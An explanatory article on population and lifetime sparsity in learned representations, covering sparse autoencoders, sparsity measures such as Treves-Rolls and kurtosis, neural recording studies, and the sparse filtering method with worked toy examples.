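# Population and lifetime sparsity in learned features, and what they do for interpretability

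## What population sparsity and lifetime sparsity mean

In machine learning and neuroscience, a representation is sparse when most of its units are inactive most of the time. This loose description covers two properties. Population sparsity means that only a few units are active on any one input, while lifetime sparsity means that any one unit is active on only a few inputs. Neuroscientists drew the distinction for recordings of nerve cells, and researchers who train artificial networks adopted it. The distinction matters for interpretability, the attempt to work out what the internal numbers of a trained network represent. Interpretability researchers widely use a tool called the sparse autoencoder, in the hope that sparse units are easier to interpret.

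Here, a feature is a property of the input that a representation may encode, such as that a photograph contains a dog or that a sentence is in French. A unit's activation is its value on one input, and the unit is active, or fires, when that value is not zero.

### The feature matrix

In *Sparse Filtering*, Ngiam, Koh and colleagues arrange the activations in a table with one row per feature and one column per input. Population sparsity requires each column to have few non-zero entries, and lifetime sparsity requires the same of each row. They justify population sparsity with the example of describing an image by the objects in it, since many objects could appear but only a few usually do. They justify lifetime sparsity on the grounds that a feature that fires on every input does not help to tell inputs apart.

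The names for these two properties vary. Foldiak and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, use "sparseness" only for population sparsity and call lifetime sparsity "selectivity". They find the term "lifetime sparseness" somewhat confusing.

What counts as a column also varies, which affects lifetime sparsity a good deal. For a language model, an input is usually one token (a word or piece of a word) read in its context. A unit that fires at random on one token in a thousand will fire somewhere in about 95% of documents of 3,000 tokens, so it is sparse over tokens but active in almost every document. Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013), in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, note that the lifetime sparsity of neurons similarly changes with the time scale of the measurement, and for that reason they consider it more ambiguous than population sparsity.

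Neither property implies the other, as three small matrices show. Each has four features (f1 to f4), four inputs (x1 to x4) and four non-zero entries.

```
A: diagonal            B: one full row        C: one full column

     x1 x2 x3 x4            x1 x2 x3 x4            x1 x2 x3 x4
f1    1  0  0  0       f1    1  1  1  1       f1    1  0  0  0
f2    0  1  0  0       f2    0  0  0  0       f2    1  0  0  0
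f3    0  0  1  0       f3    0  0  0  0       f3    1  0  0  0
f4    0  0  0  1       f4    0  0  0  0       f4    1  0  0  0
```

Matrix A is both population sparse and lifetime sparse. B is population sparse because every column has a single non-zero entry, but f1 fires on every input, so its row is full, and the other features never fire. C is lifetime sparse because each feature fires on only one input, but all four fire on the same input, so that input's column is full.

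B and C are both bad codes. The columns of B are identical, so B can't distinguish between inputs. The rows of C are identical, so C can only distinguish x1 from the rest. Foldiak and Endres use a code like C, with perfectly correlated units, as their counterexample to the idea that selective units guarantee a sparse code.

A is not ideal either. Foldiak and Endres call it a local code, with a separate unit for each item, like the keys of a keyboard. A local code of N on/off units can represent at most N items, and what a system learns about one item doesn't carry over to others. If two of the four units fire at a time, there are six possible patterns instead of four, and the gain grows steeply with the number of units. Useful sparse codes lie between a local code and a dense code, in which about half of the units are active on every input.

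Ngiam and colleagues add another property, high dispersal, which requires the mean squared entry of each row to be about the same for every feature. A and C meet this requirement, with a mean of 1/4 in each row, but B does not, with 1 in the first row and 0 in the others. Ngiam and colleagues do not consider high dispersal strictly necessary for a good representation, but they found that enforcing it prevents codes in which the same features are always active. They give principal component analysis as an example of a method that lacks high dispersal, since its largest components are active on nearly every input.

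Features with equal mean squares can, however, fire at different rates. A feature that fires on 1% of inputs with strength 10 has the same mean square as one that fires on every input with strength 1. *Towards Understanding Sparse Filtering* (Zennaro and Chen, 2016) measures dispersal by how much the summed absolute activation varies between features, and these two features' sums differ by a factor of ten.

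### Sparse autoencoders

The rows of the matrix need not be a network's own units. Each layer of a language model turns its input into a vector of activations, one number per neuron, and many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One proposed explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. A layer of 1,000 neurons can have only 1,000 directions at right angles to each other, but it can have far more that are nearly at right angles. If features lie along these nearly perpendicular directions, reading the neurons one at a time will not recover them.

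A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first in order to find those directions. The set of directions it learns is its dictionary. *LatentDiff* (2026) describes the method as splitting a signal into a sparse combination of "atoms" from an overcomplete dictionary, one with more entries than the signal has dimensions. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) writes the two halves of the network as follows:

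```
encoder:   f  = σ(W_enc · x + b_enc)
decoder:   x̂  = W_dec · f + b_dec
```

Here x is the model's activation vector and f is a much longer vector with no negative entries. The function σ, together with the sparsity constraint in training, leaves most entries of f at zero. One common rule, TopK, keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The decoder multiplies each nonzero entry by its dictionary direction and sums the results to give x̂, a reconstruction of x. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the reconstruction error, which is the squared distance between x and x̂, while keeping f sparse. These goals conflict because x is easier to reconstruct with more nonzero entries.

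Each entry of f is a latent. Much of the literature calls latents features, but nothing in training forces a latent to match a real property of the input. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports signs that latents in SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, mix correlated features when the SAE allows very few or very many active latents per input.

The definitions carry over unchanged when the rows of the feature matrix are latents. An input's L0 is the number of latents active on it, which authors usually report as an average over inputs. A latent's density is the fraction of inputs on which it fires. A latent is dead if it does not fire over a very large sample. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* defines a latent as dense if it fires on more than 10% of inputs.

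### Average L0 equals the sum of the densities

L0 counts down the columns and density counts along the rows. Both count the same entries, so one fixes the average of the other. Take M inputs and F latents, and let a(j,i) be 1 if latent j is active on input i and 0 if it is not. Then:

```
average L0  =  (1/M) · Σ_i Σ_j a(j,i)
            =  Σ_j [ (1/M) · Σ_i a(j,i) ]
            =  Σ_j density_j
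```

The latents' densities sum to the average L0, because the two calculations differ only in the order of summation. Dividing the average L0 by the number of latents, F, gives the mean density. Foldiak and Endres state the equivalent for on/off neurons, where average sparseness and average selectivity both equal the number of active entries in the table divided by the total number of entries.

An SAE with 16,384 latents and an average L0 of 64 therefore has a mean density of 64/16,384, or 0.39%, which can be calculated without measuring any individual latent. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) reports this check on a trained SAE with 32 active latents out of 4,096. The measured mean density was about 0.78%, which matches 32/4,096. The match confirms that the activation rule works as intended, but it isn't evidence about how individual latents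 behave.

The identity fixes the sum of the latents' firing rates but not how that sum is divided among them. A mean of 0.39% fits both an SAE in which every latent fires on 0.39% of inputs and an SAE with 64 latents that fire on every input and 16,320 dead ones, which is matrix B on a larger scale. The sum does limit the number of dense latents. Each contributes more than 0.1 to the total of 64, so there must be fewer than 640 of them, about 3.9% of the dictionary. Even well below this limit, a few dense latents can account for a large part of the total. For example, twenty that fire on half of all inputs contribute ten of the 64.

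Actual distributions tend to be lopsided without reaching the extreme. The text-to-speech SAE has a long-tailed distribution of densities and no dead latents when tested on one million tokens. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built from about 16,000 artificial features, uses base firing probabilities from 0.4 down to 0.0005 and has an L0 of 34. Its mean density is therefore about 0.2%, and the highest base probability is nearly 200 times that.

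The identity also holds for any group of latents, because densities add. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) divides its latents into a core and a remainder with separate average L0s. In one variant, only the remainder has a fixed budget, so the overall L0 can change with the core's activity.

An average L0 also hides differences between inputs. It is 1 for all three small matrices, including C, where one input activates every feature and the others activate none.

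### Measuring sparsity

Counting nonzero entries works when each entry is clearly zero or nonzero. For graded activity, researchers use measures that also account for the size of the values. Each formula below applies to N non-negative values r_1 to r_N, taken from a column for population sparsity or from a row for lifetime sparsity. The exception is density, which is defined only for rows. In the kurtosis formula, μ is the mean of the values and σ is their standard deviation.

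| Measure | Formula | One of four active | All four equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of r_i ≠ 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Density | (number of r_i ≠ 0) / N | 0.25 | 1 |
| L1/L2 ratio | Σ r_i / √(Σ r_i²) | 1 | 2 |
| Treves-Rolls | (Σ r_i / N)² / (Σ r_i² / N) | 0.25 | 1 |
| Kurtosis | (1/N) · Σ ((r_i − μ)/σ)⁴ | 2.33 | no value |

L0 and density ignore the strength of activations, so an activation of 0.0001 counts as much as one of 100. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, consider L0 unsuitable for noisy data for this reason. The usual fix is to count only values above a threshold, though the result then depends on the threshold chosen. Berkes, White and Fiser, in *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex*, use such a threshold to measure activity sparseness, which is one minus the fraction of neurons above it.

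The L1/L2 ratio runs from 1, when a single unit is active, to √N, when all N units are equally active. Multiplying every activation by the same constant leaves the ratio unchanged, whereas a network can reduce the plain sum (L1) by making all its activations smaller. The ratio does not depend on the number of inactive units, so one active unit in four and one in 16,384 both score 1. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) corrects for length by subtracting 1 from the ratio and dividing by √n − 1, where n is the number of inputs, which gives a score from 0 to 1. The method applies this to each latent across inputs, after subtracting a learned offset, so it measures the sparsity of rows.

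Treves-Rolls sparseness, a common measure in neuroscience, is the square of the mean activity divided by the mean of the squared activities. If one unit in four has activity 1 and the rest are at zero, this is (1/16)/(1/4) = 1/4. In general, if k of N units are equally active and the rest are at zero, the result is k/N. Rolls and Tovee (1995) explain the measure this way in *Sparseness of the Neuronal Representation of Stimuli*, with 0.2 meaning 20% on and 80% at zero. The measure also equals (L1/L2)²/N, so it always agrees with the L1/L2 ratio on which of two vectors with the same number of entries is sparser. Low values mean sparse, but this is easy to misread because Berkes and colleagues and others use a rescaled form, (1 − a)/(1 − 1/N), where a is the original value and high values mean sparse. When one of four units is active, the original value is 0.25 and the rescaled value is 1.

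Weak activity barely affects the Treves-Rolls measure. With one unit at 10 and ninety-nine at 0.01, it is 0.012, close to the 0.01 for a single active unit in a hundred, while L0 is 100. A constant baseline affects it strongly. Adding 1 to each of the responses 4, 0, 0, 0 raises it from 0.25 to 0.57. The formula is undefined when every value is zero, so Berkes and colleagues discard moments without neural activity. Doing the same for an SAE would drop every dead latent from the lifetime average.

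With empty rows and columns left out, Treves-Rolls does separate the matrices that average L0 could not:

| Matrix | Average L0 | Population Treves-Rolls | Lifetime Treves-Rolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

So the counting identity does not extend to graded measures. According to Berkes and colleagues, average population and lifetime sparseness are equal if the units are statistically independent, but dependencies between units make the two differ, as measurements of neural codes have shown.

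Kurtosis describes how heavy the tails of a distribution are; a normal distribution scores 3, and many authors subtract 3 from the result. Because the formula removes the mean first, kurtosis doesn't depend on where the peak lies. An on/off unit that fires on 1% of inputs and one that fires on 99% both score about 98, which is awkward for a measure of lifetime sparsity. A population of on/off units with one in four active scores lower than a normal distribution. *Tutorial 1*, a teaching notebook on sparsity by Mudrik and Pitkow, measures the kurtosis of one pixel's brightness in a video. As a rising threshold sets more of the values to zero, kurtosis falls at first and only later rises sharply. Foldiak and Endres doubt that kurtosis is sensible for realistic, non-negative responses, and SAE latents are also non-negative.

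Hurley and Rickard compared fifteen measures against six criteria, several of them from the economics of inequality. For instance, shifting activity from a strong unit to a weak one should lower sparsity, and adding inactive units should raise it. L0 fails the first of these because it only counts non-zero entries, and [0, 1, 3, 5] and [0, 2, 3, 4] have the same number. Only the Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of wealth, met all six criteria.

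Hurley and Rickard also require that the order of the values make no difference, and every measure above has this property. The measures therefore don't show which tokens a latent fires on, which is a large omission for interpretability. A latent that fires on a random 0.4% of tokens can have exactly the same density, Treves-Rolls value and kurtosis as one that fires only on mentions of a single city, so one has to look at the tokens to tell them apart.

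## What measurements of neural codes found

Neuroscientists expected the brain to use sparse codes long before they could record from enough neurons to check. The idea is part of efficient coding, the view that a sensory system should convey as much as possible about the world with as little activity as possible.

Berkes and colleagues list the expected benefits of sparse codes, drawing partly on a 1994 paper by David Field. A code with few active neurons needs fewer spikes, the electrical pulses that neurons send, so it uses less energy. It should also improve the signal-to-noise ratio, make suspicious coincidences easier to detect, and let an associative memory store more patterns. In *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) cite a rough estimate, based on energy use, that fewer than 1% of the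 neurons in any brain area should be substantially active at once.

When researchers trained a model to describe natural images with few active units, its units came to resemble the simple cells of primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process images. Each simple cell responds to an edge or stripe with a particular orientation, width and location, a pattern close to a Gabor function.

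### Why lifetime sparsity stood in for population sparsity

Much of this theory concerns population sparsity, but experimenters mostly measured lifetime sparsity. A microelectrode picks up one neuron or a few, so an experimenter could show one neuron hundreds of images but could not simultaneously record hundreds of neurons responding to the same image. According to Lehky, Kiani and colleagues (2011), in *Statistics of visual responses in primate inferotemporal cortex to object stimuli*, experimenters and modellers, including Rolls and Tovee, implicitly treated the two properties as interchangeable.

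Substituting lifetime sparsity for population sparsity does little harm when responses are on/off, because the two have equal averages. But neuroscientists usually measured lifetime sparsity by kurtosis, and with kurtosis the averages can differ. Kurtosis also ignores scale, so if every neuron doubles its firing rate, the code uses twice as many spikes but has the same kurtosis. Willmore, Mazer and Gallant similarly noted in 2011 that a code can have high lifetime sparsity however many spikes it uses, so high lifetime sparsity is not evidence that a code saves energy.

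### Willmore and Tolhurst's comparison of codes

In 2001 Willmore and Tolhurst tested whether lifetime sparseness could substitute for population sparseness, using artificial codes, where they could compute every response. They measured the population sparseness of several biologically inspired codes for natural images in three ways: kurtosis across units, the Treves-Rolls measure, and activity sparseness. The three measures agreed closely, but lifetime kurtosis was uncorrelated with population sparseness across the codes.

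The ranking of the codes was also unexpected. Principal components, the directions along which a set of images varies most, had the highest population sparseness. Gabor-like codes had rather low population sparseness, though many researchers had assumed it was high because the units in these codes have high lifetime kurtosis.

A toy calculation shows how correlated responses can produce the Gabor result. Each of 1,000 filters responds to an image patch with a random draw from a normal distribution, multiplied by the patch's contrast. One patch in ten has a contrast of 1, and the rest are almost blank. Each filter's response is therefore near zero on nine patches in ten and often large on the tenth, which gives it a lifetime kurtosis of about 3 × 0.1/0.1² = 30, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. But the large responses of all the filters occur on the same patches. Within one patch,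 the contrast multiplies every response equally, which doesn't affect kurtosis, so the population kurtosis is only about 3. This is a graded version of matrix C, where four features fired on the same input.

Principal components behave more like matrix B, where one feature fired on everything. A few components account for most of the variance in natural images, so the same few units dominate on nearly every image. If the contrast is constant and 100 of the filters have an ordinary range of responses while the other 900 barely respond, each filter's responses still follow a normal distribution, so its lifetime kurtosis is 3. But only about 100 filters have sizeable responses on any patch, so the population kurtosis is about 30.

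| Toy code | Lifetime kurtosis | Population kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| All filters share the patch's contrast | about 30 | about 3 |
| A tenth of the filters have nearly all the range | 3 | about 30 |

The second row is also an exception to the rule that the two sparsities match when units are independent. The filters there are independent, but the two measures differ tenfold because the filters have unequal ranges. Berkes and colleagues correct for this by rescaling each unit's activity to a common size before computing population sparseness.

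Lehky and colleagues found the same effect in real neurons. They recorded the responses of 674 cells to 806 photographs of objects in two macaques' inferotemporal cortex, a high-level area involved in recognising objects. They then computed kurtosis across cells for each photograph (population sparseness) and across photographs for each cell (single-neuron selectivity). Population sparseness was higher, mainly because some neurons had a much wider range of responses than others. Franco and colleagues had earlier concluded that the two were identical, but from a much smaller sample of cells in the same area. The electrodes would have missed any cell that stayed silent throughout the search for neurons, although Lehky and colleagues expect such cells to be few.

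### Recordings of single neurons in visual and auditory cortex

Early recordings with natural images supported the theory. In *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision* (2000), Vinje and Gallant found that individual V1 neurons in awake macaques became more selective when the image extended beyond the small region that drives a neuron directly. The population response also became sparser, and pairs of neurons became much less correlated. Weliky, Fiser and colleagues (2003) recorded from many sites on the surface of ferret visual cortex and found high lifetime sparseness, high population sparseness and high dispersal. Ngiam and colleagues later sought the same three properties in trained features.

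Tolhurst, Smyth and Thompson (2009) were more sceptical, concluding in *The Sparseness of Neuronal Responses in Ferret Primary Visual Cortex* that the responses they measured do not fit a code in which neurons fire rarely but reliably. They flashed natural scenes at anaesthetised ferrets and recorded 89 neurons. Only 12 responded to fewer than 5% of the images, while half responded to more than 25%. The median firing rate, 4.1 spikes per second, was slightly higher than predicted from the energy that firing uses. Responses to the same image also varied between showings, which inflated the sparseness measures.

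Willmore, Mazer and Gallant measured lifetime sparseness in three successive areas of macaque visual cortex, V1, V2 and V4, during the presentation of natural images, and found that it did not increase from one area to the next. One might expect an increase if the visual system were built to maximise lifetime sparseness. Firing rates during a demanding visual task also exceeded theoretical energy limits. In all three areas, an exponential distribution described the responses well, with low rates the most common and higher ones steadily rarer. For a fixed average rate, this distribution lets a neuron transmit the most information. The data therefore fit a system that maximises information within a limited energy supply, with moderate sparseness as a by-product.

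Karantzas, Franke and colleagues also found similar distributions of lifetime sparsity across visual areas in a larger study, *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (November 2026). They recorded 453 neurons in macaque V1 and 394 in V4, and trained networks to predict each neuron's responses. They kept the 443 V1 and 205 V4 neurons that the networks predicted well and computed their responses to 1.2 million images. Lifetime sparsity formed a continuum in both areas, and many neurons were not sparse at all. These neurons were still selective. They fired at a steady background rate, which rose for one kind of visual feature and fell for another.

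Karantzas and colleagues did not measure population sparseness, but they suggest that it could stay high even if individual neurons respond broadly, as long as different neurons are active for different images. For on/off responses, average population sparseness equals average lifetime sparseness, so this can be true only for graded measures, where a few strong responses may outweigh many weak ones.

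Sparse activity need not come from narrow tuning, as recordings from the auditory cortex show. *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex* reports that half of the recorded neurons in rat auditory cortex responded to none of the simple sounds in the experiment. Many of the others responded to a broad range of frequencies, but only briefly and usually with a small change in firing rate. Only a small fraction of neurons responded vigorously to any one tone, largely because so many hardly responded at all.

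### Changes with development and anaesthesia

A measured sparseness of, say, 0.6 is hard to judge without knowing the value for an optimally sparse brain. Berkes and colleagues avoided this problem by looking at how sparseness changes. They first trained a standard sparse coding model on natural images and confirmed that both population and lifetime sparseness rose as it learned. If V1 works the same way, its activity should become sparser as a young animal gains visual experience.

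Berkes and colleagues recorded from 15 ferrets, aged from about 29 days, when the eyes open, to 151 days, while the animals watched scenes from a movie. Sparseness fell with age on all three measures, with rank correlations of −0.65 for lifetime sparseness, −0.75 for population sparseness and −0.79 for activity sparseness. Statistical dependence between neurons rose over the same period, and they think this explains the fall in population sparseness.

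Berkes and colleagues used anaesthesia to test whether competition between units makes a network's code sparse. Suppose a network must explain an input of 2 using two units, with weights 1 and 1.3. It could set the first unit to 2, set the second to about 1.54, or use a mixture of both. For only one unit to end up active, the two must compete through the connections between them. When Berkes and colleagues weakened these connections in their model, both population and lifetime sparseness fell. The anaesthetic isoflurane appears to have a similar effect in the brain, because low doses disrupt signals within the cortex but leave input from the eyes mostly intact. Sparseness should therefore fall under anaesthesia.

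Instead, in three rats watching a film of a walk in the woods, all three measures of sparsity increased with the dose of anaesthetic. This also casts doubt on earlier reports of very sparse activity, because most of those came from anaesthetised animals. Each electrode combined the spikes of several cells, which lowers the absolute scores, but Berkes and colleagues argue that comparisons between conditions still hold.

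Zylberberg and DeWeese dispute what the ferret result implies. They simulated a sparse coding network whose neurons inhibit one another and adjust their thresholds to maintain a target firing rate. Sparseness fell during learning when the network started with high thresholds and strong inhibition, and rose when both started lower. Both versions ended up about equally sparse, with units that resembled those of macaque V1. In the best-known earlier sparse coding model, sparseness could also rise or fall, depending on the starting weights. A fall during development is therefore compatible with sparse coding, although the anaesthesia result rests on a different prediction.

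The time scale may matter too. Homann, Kim and colleagues found that V1 responses became sparser when animals passively viewed the same images over several days, mainly because neurons with low or moderate activity responded less.

### Recordings of large populations

Calcium imaging removed the main obstacle to measuring population sparsity directly by letting researchers record hundreds of neurons at once. A fluorescent indicator makes neurons brighten when they fire, and a microscope records the changes. Froudarakis, Berens and colleagues used this method to record up to 510 neurons at a time in mice in *Population code in mouse V1 facilitates read-out of natural scenes* (2014). They compared responses to natural movies with responses to scrambled versions that had the same spatial frequencies but no recognisable structure.

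In anaesthetised mice, natural movies raised population sparseness from 0.21 to 0.26 and lifetime sparseness from 0.28 to 0.35, with almost no change in the average firing rate. Population sparseness rose at 293 of 315 recording sites. Of the response properties compared, population sparseness best predicted how well a simple classifier could tell scenes apart. Awake mice showed the same pattern when they were running or moving their whiskers, but not when they sat still.

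Across these sites the two kinds of sparseness were strongly correlated (0.87), whereas Willmore and Tolhurst found no correlation across artificial codes. The results are compatible because the sites all sample similar tissue, while Willmore and Tolhurst compared codes that differ in design. Froudarakis and colleagues point out that the correlation could fail, for example if learning tuned many neurons to the same stimulus. Each neuron would become more selective, but they would all fire together, so population sparseness would fall.

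Tang and colleagues report far sparser activity in macaques. They showed 2,250 natural images to two awake animals and imaged 1,225 V1 neurons in one and 982 in the other. On an average image, only 0.49% and 0.42% of the neurons responded at more than half of their own peak. Lifetime sparseness was nearly the same, at 0.49% and 0.41%, which Tang and colleagues present as the first direct evidence that population and lifetime sparseness are comparable. But the match follows from arithmetic, because both percentages count the same strong responses in the same table of neurons and images.

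The 0.5% figure also depends on what counts as a response. Tang and colleagues counted only responses above half of a neuron's peak, so the figure can't be compared with the 25% of images that drove half of the ferret neurons. Showing more images can only raise a neuron's peak, which can only lower the share of neurons that pass the threshold on a given image. In the published reviews of *Large-scale two-photon imaging*, a referee warned that calcium signals may miss weak firing, and suggested checking how the result would change if apparently silent neurons were firing at up to 10 spikes per second.

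Weak responses do carry information. A decoder using the full population's responses identified which of the 2,250 images an animal had seen 54% of the time for one monkey and 38% for the other, compared with 0.04% by chance. Using only the strongest 0.5% of responses, it was correct 28% and 21% of the time, about half as often. To reach 99% of its full accuracy, it needed the strongest 40% of responses in one monkey and 30% in the other.

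Activity can be about as sparse outside the visual system. *Feature leakage and the identifiability of direct-dependency entropy models of neural activity* (2026) analyses a recording of 1,485 neurons in CA1, a region of the hippocampus. The median neuron was active in 1.3% of time bins and the mean was 1.9%, so a minority of more active neurons raised the average. On average, about 28 neurons were active in each bin (1.9% of 1,485). How much that number varies between bins depends on how strongly the neurons' activity is correlated, which can't be determined from their individual firing rates.

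## Sparse filtering

Neuroscientists used population and lifetime sparsity to describe existing codes. In 2011 Ngiam and colleagues turned these properties into a training method called sparse filtering. At the time, most methods for learning features from unlabelled data tried to model the data, for instance by learning features from which each input could be reconstructed. Sparse filtering instead optimises only the sparsity of the feature matrix, so it shows what a sparsity objective can do without a reconstruction term.

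Sparse filtering was also easy to use. Its only setting to tune is the number of features, while a sparse restricted Boltzmann machine, a popular alternative, had up to half a dozen.

### How the objective works

Each feature j has a vector of weights, w_j, and these weights are all that training can change. For input x(i), the calculation runs as follows:

```
1. linear map             u_j(i) = w_j · x(i)
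2. soft absolute value    f_j(i) = √( u_j(i)² + ε ),   ε = 0.00000001
3. normalise each row     divide f_j by the length of row j
4. normalise each column  divide each input's values by the length of its column
5. minimise               the sum of all entries in the matrix
```

The length of a row or column is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Step 2 makes every value positive, and the small constant ε keeps the function smooth at zero and prevents any activation from falling below 0.0001. Step 3 gives every feature the same total squared activity, and step 4 does the same for every input. The loss for one input is then the L1/L2 ratio of its column after step 3, which ranges from 1, when a single feature is active, to √F, when all F features are equally active.

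Two features and two inputs are enough to see this:

| Rows at the start | Rows after both normalisations | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) and (4, 3) | (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) | 2.8 |
| (5, 0) and (0, 5) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2.0 |

Every row starts with length 5, so the two codes have the same total squared activity and differ only in how it is spread. The sparse filtering objective is close to its maximum for two inputs (2√2, or about 2.83) on the upper code and at its minimum on the lower code.

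The objective for one input also equals √(F·a), where a is the Treves-Rolls sparseness of that input's column after step 3. Ngiam and colleagues describe their objective as a rescaled square root of this measure. In the example, the objective per input falls from 1.4 to 1 as a falls from 0.98 to 0.5.

Applying these steps to the three small matrices from the first section shows the combined effect of the normalisations. With four features, the objective for each input can range from 1 to 2.

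| Matrix | Cost per input |
|---|---|
| A: each feature fires on its own input | 1 |
| B: one feature fires on every input | 2 |
| C: every feature fires on the same input | 2 |

The two bad codes, B and C, both get the worst possible score, even though B has only one non-zero entry in each column. Step 2 leaves B's three dead features at 0.0001 on every input. Step 3 then scales them up until they are as strong as the feature that fires, so the dead features become always-on and every column ends up with four equal entries. In C, the column for x1 has four equal entries from the start, and step 4 scales up the faint, equal entries in the other columns.

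### Competition and divisive normalisation

Features compete because step 4 fixes the length of each column. Suppose two features both have the value 1 on an input after step 3. Step 4 turns each into 0.71, and their sum, which the method minimises, is 1.41. If the first feature rises to 2 and the second stays at 1, the normalised values become 0.89 and 0.45, and the sum falls to 1.34. The second feature's normalised value has dropped by more than a third, even though its own response did not change.

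If r_1 to r_F are the values in a column before step 4, differentiating the cost shows that raising one of them lowers the cost when it is above Σr²/Σr and raises the cost when it is below. For the values 2 and 1, this threshold is 5/3. Training therefore tends to make strong responses stronger and weak ones weaker, but it can't adjust the responses to each input separately because all inputs share the same weights.

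Neuroscientists call this kind of division divisive normalisation. According to *Relating sparse and predictive coding to divisive normalization*, they introduced it to explain responses in cat visual cortex that linear models could not. *Perceptual resolution of ambiguity* gives the usual form, in which a neuron's activity is its input divided by the sum of a constant and its neighbours' pooled activity. Some researchers regard this as a standard operation that many parts of the cortex perform. In *Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex*, a model that learned its own normalisation pool predicted the responses of macaque V1 neurons to natural images better than models based on linear filters or wavelets.

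Object-recognition systems already used divisive normalisation as a processing stage, and Ngiam and colleagues made it part of learning. Their version weights every feature equally in the pool and adds no constant to the denominator. Without that constant, a nearly blank image patch gets a code as strong as a vivid patch's, rather than the weak responses it would otherwise produce.

This also prevents a feature from having high lifetime sparsity merely because most inputs are faint. In the toy code that illustrated Willmore and Tolhurst's result, shared contrast alone gave the filters a high lifetime kurtosis. Dividing each column by its length cancels the contrast, and the kurtosis drops from about 30 to about 3.

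### Whether lifetime sparsity follows

The objective acts directly on population sparsity, through the columns. Ngiam and colleagues argue that lifetime sparsity follows if the features also have high dispersal. A population-sparse matrix must contain many zeros, and high dispersal should spread them roughly evenly among the rows. Every row must then contain many zeros, so every feature is lifetime sparse.

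The weak step is the claim that the zeros are spread across features. Features with equal mean squared activations can fire at different rates, so a feature can satisfy dispersal without having any zeros.

That happens, for example, with 100 inputs and eleven features if one feature is 1 on every input and each of the other ten is 1 on its own group of ten inputs and 0 elsewhere.

| | Always-on feature | Each narrow feature |
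|---|---|---|
| Inputs on which it fires | 100 | 10 |
| Value when active, after row normalisation | 0.100 | 0.316 |
| Value when active, after column normalisation | 0.302 | 0.953 |
| Sum of squares over all inputs | 9.09 | 9.09 |

All eleven features have the same squared activity at the end, so dispersal is perfect. Only two are active on each input, so the code is population sparse. But one feature is active on every input, which population sparsity and high dispersal do not rule out.

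The objective does discourage an always-on feature, since the loss is 1.255 per input against a minimum of 1. But this pressure weakens as the number of features grows. With G narrow features sharing the inputs equally, the loss per input is (1 + √G)/√(1 + G). This equals 1.09 for a hundred narrow features and 1.01 for ten thousand. In a large dictionary of this kind, an always-on feature adds almost nothing to the loss, although its activation also becomes weak.

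The argument does hold at the minimum. If exactly one feature is active on each input, with the value 1, then a feature's sum of squares is the number of inputs on which it fires. Equal sums of squares then mean equal firing rates, so each of F features fires on 1/F of the inputs. Ngiam and colleagues report that their trained features were lifetime sparse, though the two properties alone don't guarantee this.

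The method does not strictly enforce dispersal either. Step 3 equalises the rows, but step 4 then rescales the columns and can make the rows unequal again. For example, the always-on feature could stay while the other ten fire only on the first input and are exactly zero elsewhere. The first input then adds about 3.2 to the objective and the other 99 add 1 each, for an average of only 1.02. This is lower than in the earlier example, yet the code is nearly useless because 99 of the 100 inputs look identical. In the final matrix, the always-on feature has about a thousand times the squared activity of any other.

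Romero, Radeva and Gatta (2014), in *No more meta-parameter tuning in unsupervised sparse feature learning*, also objected that high dispersal doesn't guarantee that a feature has only a few activations. Their alternative fixes the firing rates directly. For each batch of inputs, an algorithm builds a target matrix in which each input activates exactly one feature and all features fire equally often over the training set. It picks the feature with the strongest response after subtracting a penalty that grows each time that feature is picked. Training then moves the network's output towards the target, which rules out both always-on and dead features. The drawback is that the target is a local code, with the limits of one-unit-per-item codes.

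### What the experiments tested

Ngiam and colleagues first trained sparse filtering on 200,000 patches of natural images, each 16 pixels square. The features came to resemble edge-like Gabor functions, as they had with earlier sparse methods. The new result was learning such features without reconstructing the images or explicitly modeling them.

Sparse filtering's clearest advantage was speed. It was about as fast as its competitors on small colour patches. On patches of 32 by 32 pixels, which have 3,072 input values, it ran at least four times as fast as sparse coding and independent component analysis (ICA), a method that looks for statistically independent components. Sparse coding must solve an optimisation problem to find each input's code, and ICA must keep its filters at right angles to one another, which takes a lot of computation when there are many filters.

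The remaining tests used the features for classification. STL-10 is a set of photographs in ten categories, with 100,000 unlabelled images for learning features and far fewer labelled ones for training a classifier.

| Features given to the classifier | Accuracy on STL-10 |
|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 31.8% |
| ICA | 48.0% |
| Sparse filtering's architecture with random weights | 50.2% |
| K-means clustering | 51.5% |
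| Sparse filtering | 53.5% |

The system with random weights had the same architecture and divisive normalisation as sparse filtering, but its filters were untrained. It beat raw pixels by 18.4 points, compared with 21.7 for sparse filtering, so learning the filters added 3.3 points. Romero and colleagues later reached 56.6% with the same number of features by enforcing both population and lifetime sparsity. Their network also used a different activation function and training procedure, so the gain may not all come from lifetime sparsity.

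The TIMIT task was to assign short sounds from recorded speech to 39 classes. With a linear classifier, sparse filtering's features scored 75.7%, compared with 76.8% for sparse coding and 67.2% for the standard acoustic measurements that both methods learned from. With a more flexible classifier, the standard measurements alone reached 80.4%, and adding sparse filtering's features raised this only to 80.5%. The learned features seem mostly to have made the information easier for a simple classifier to use.

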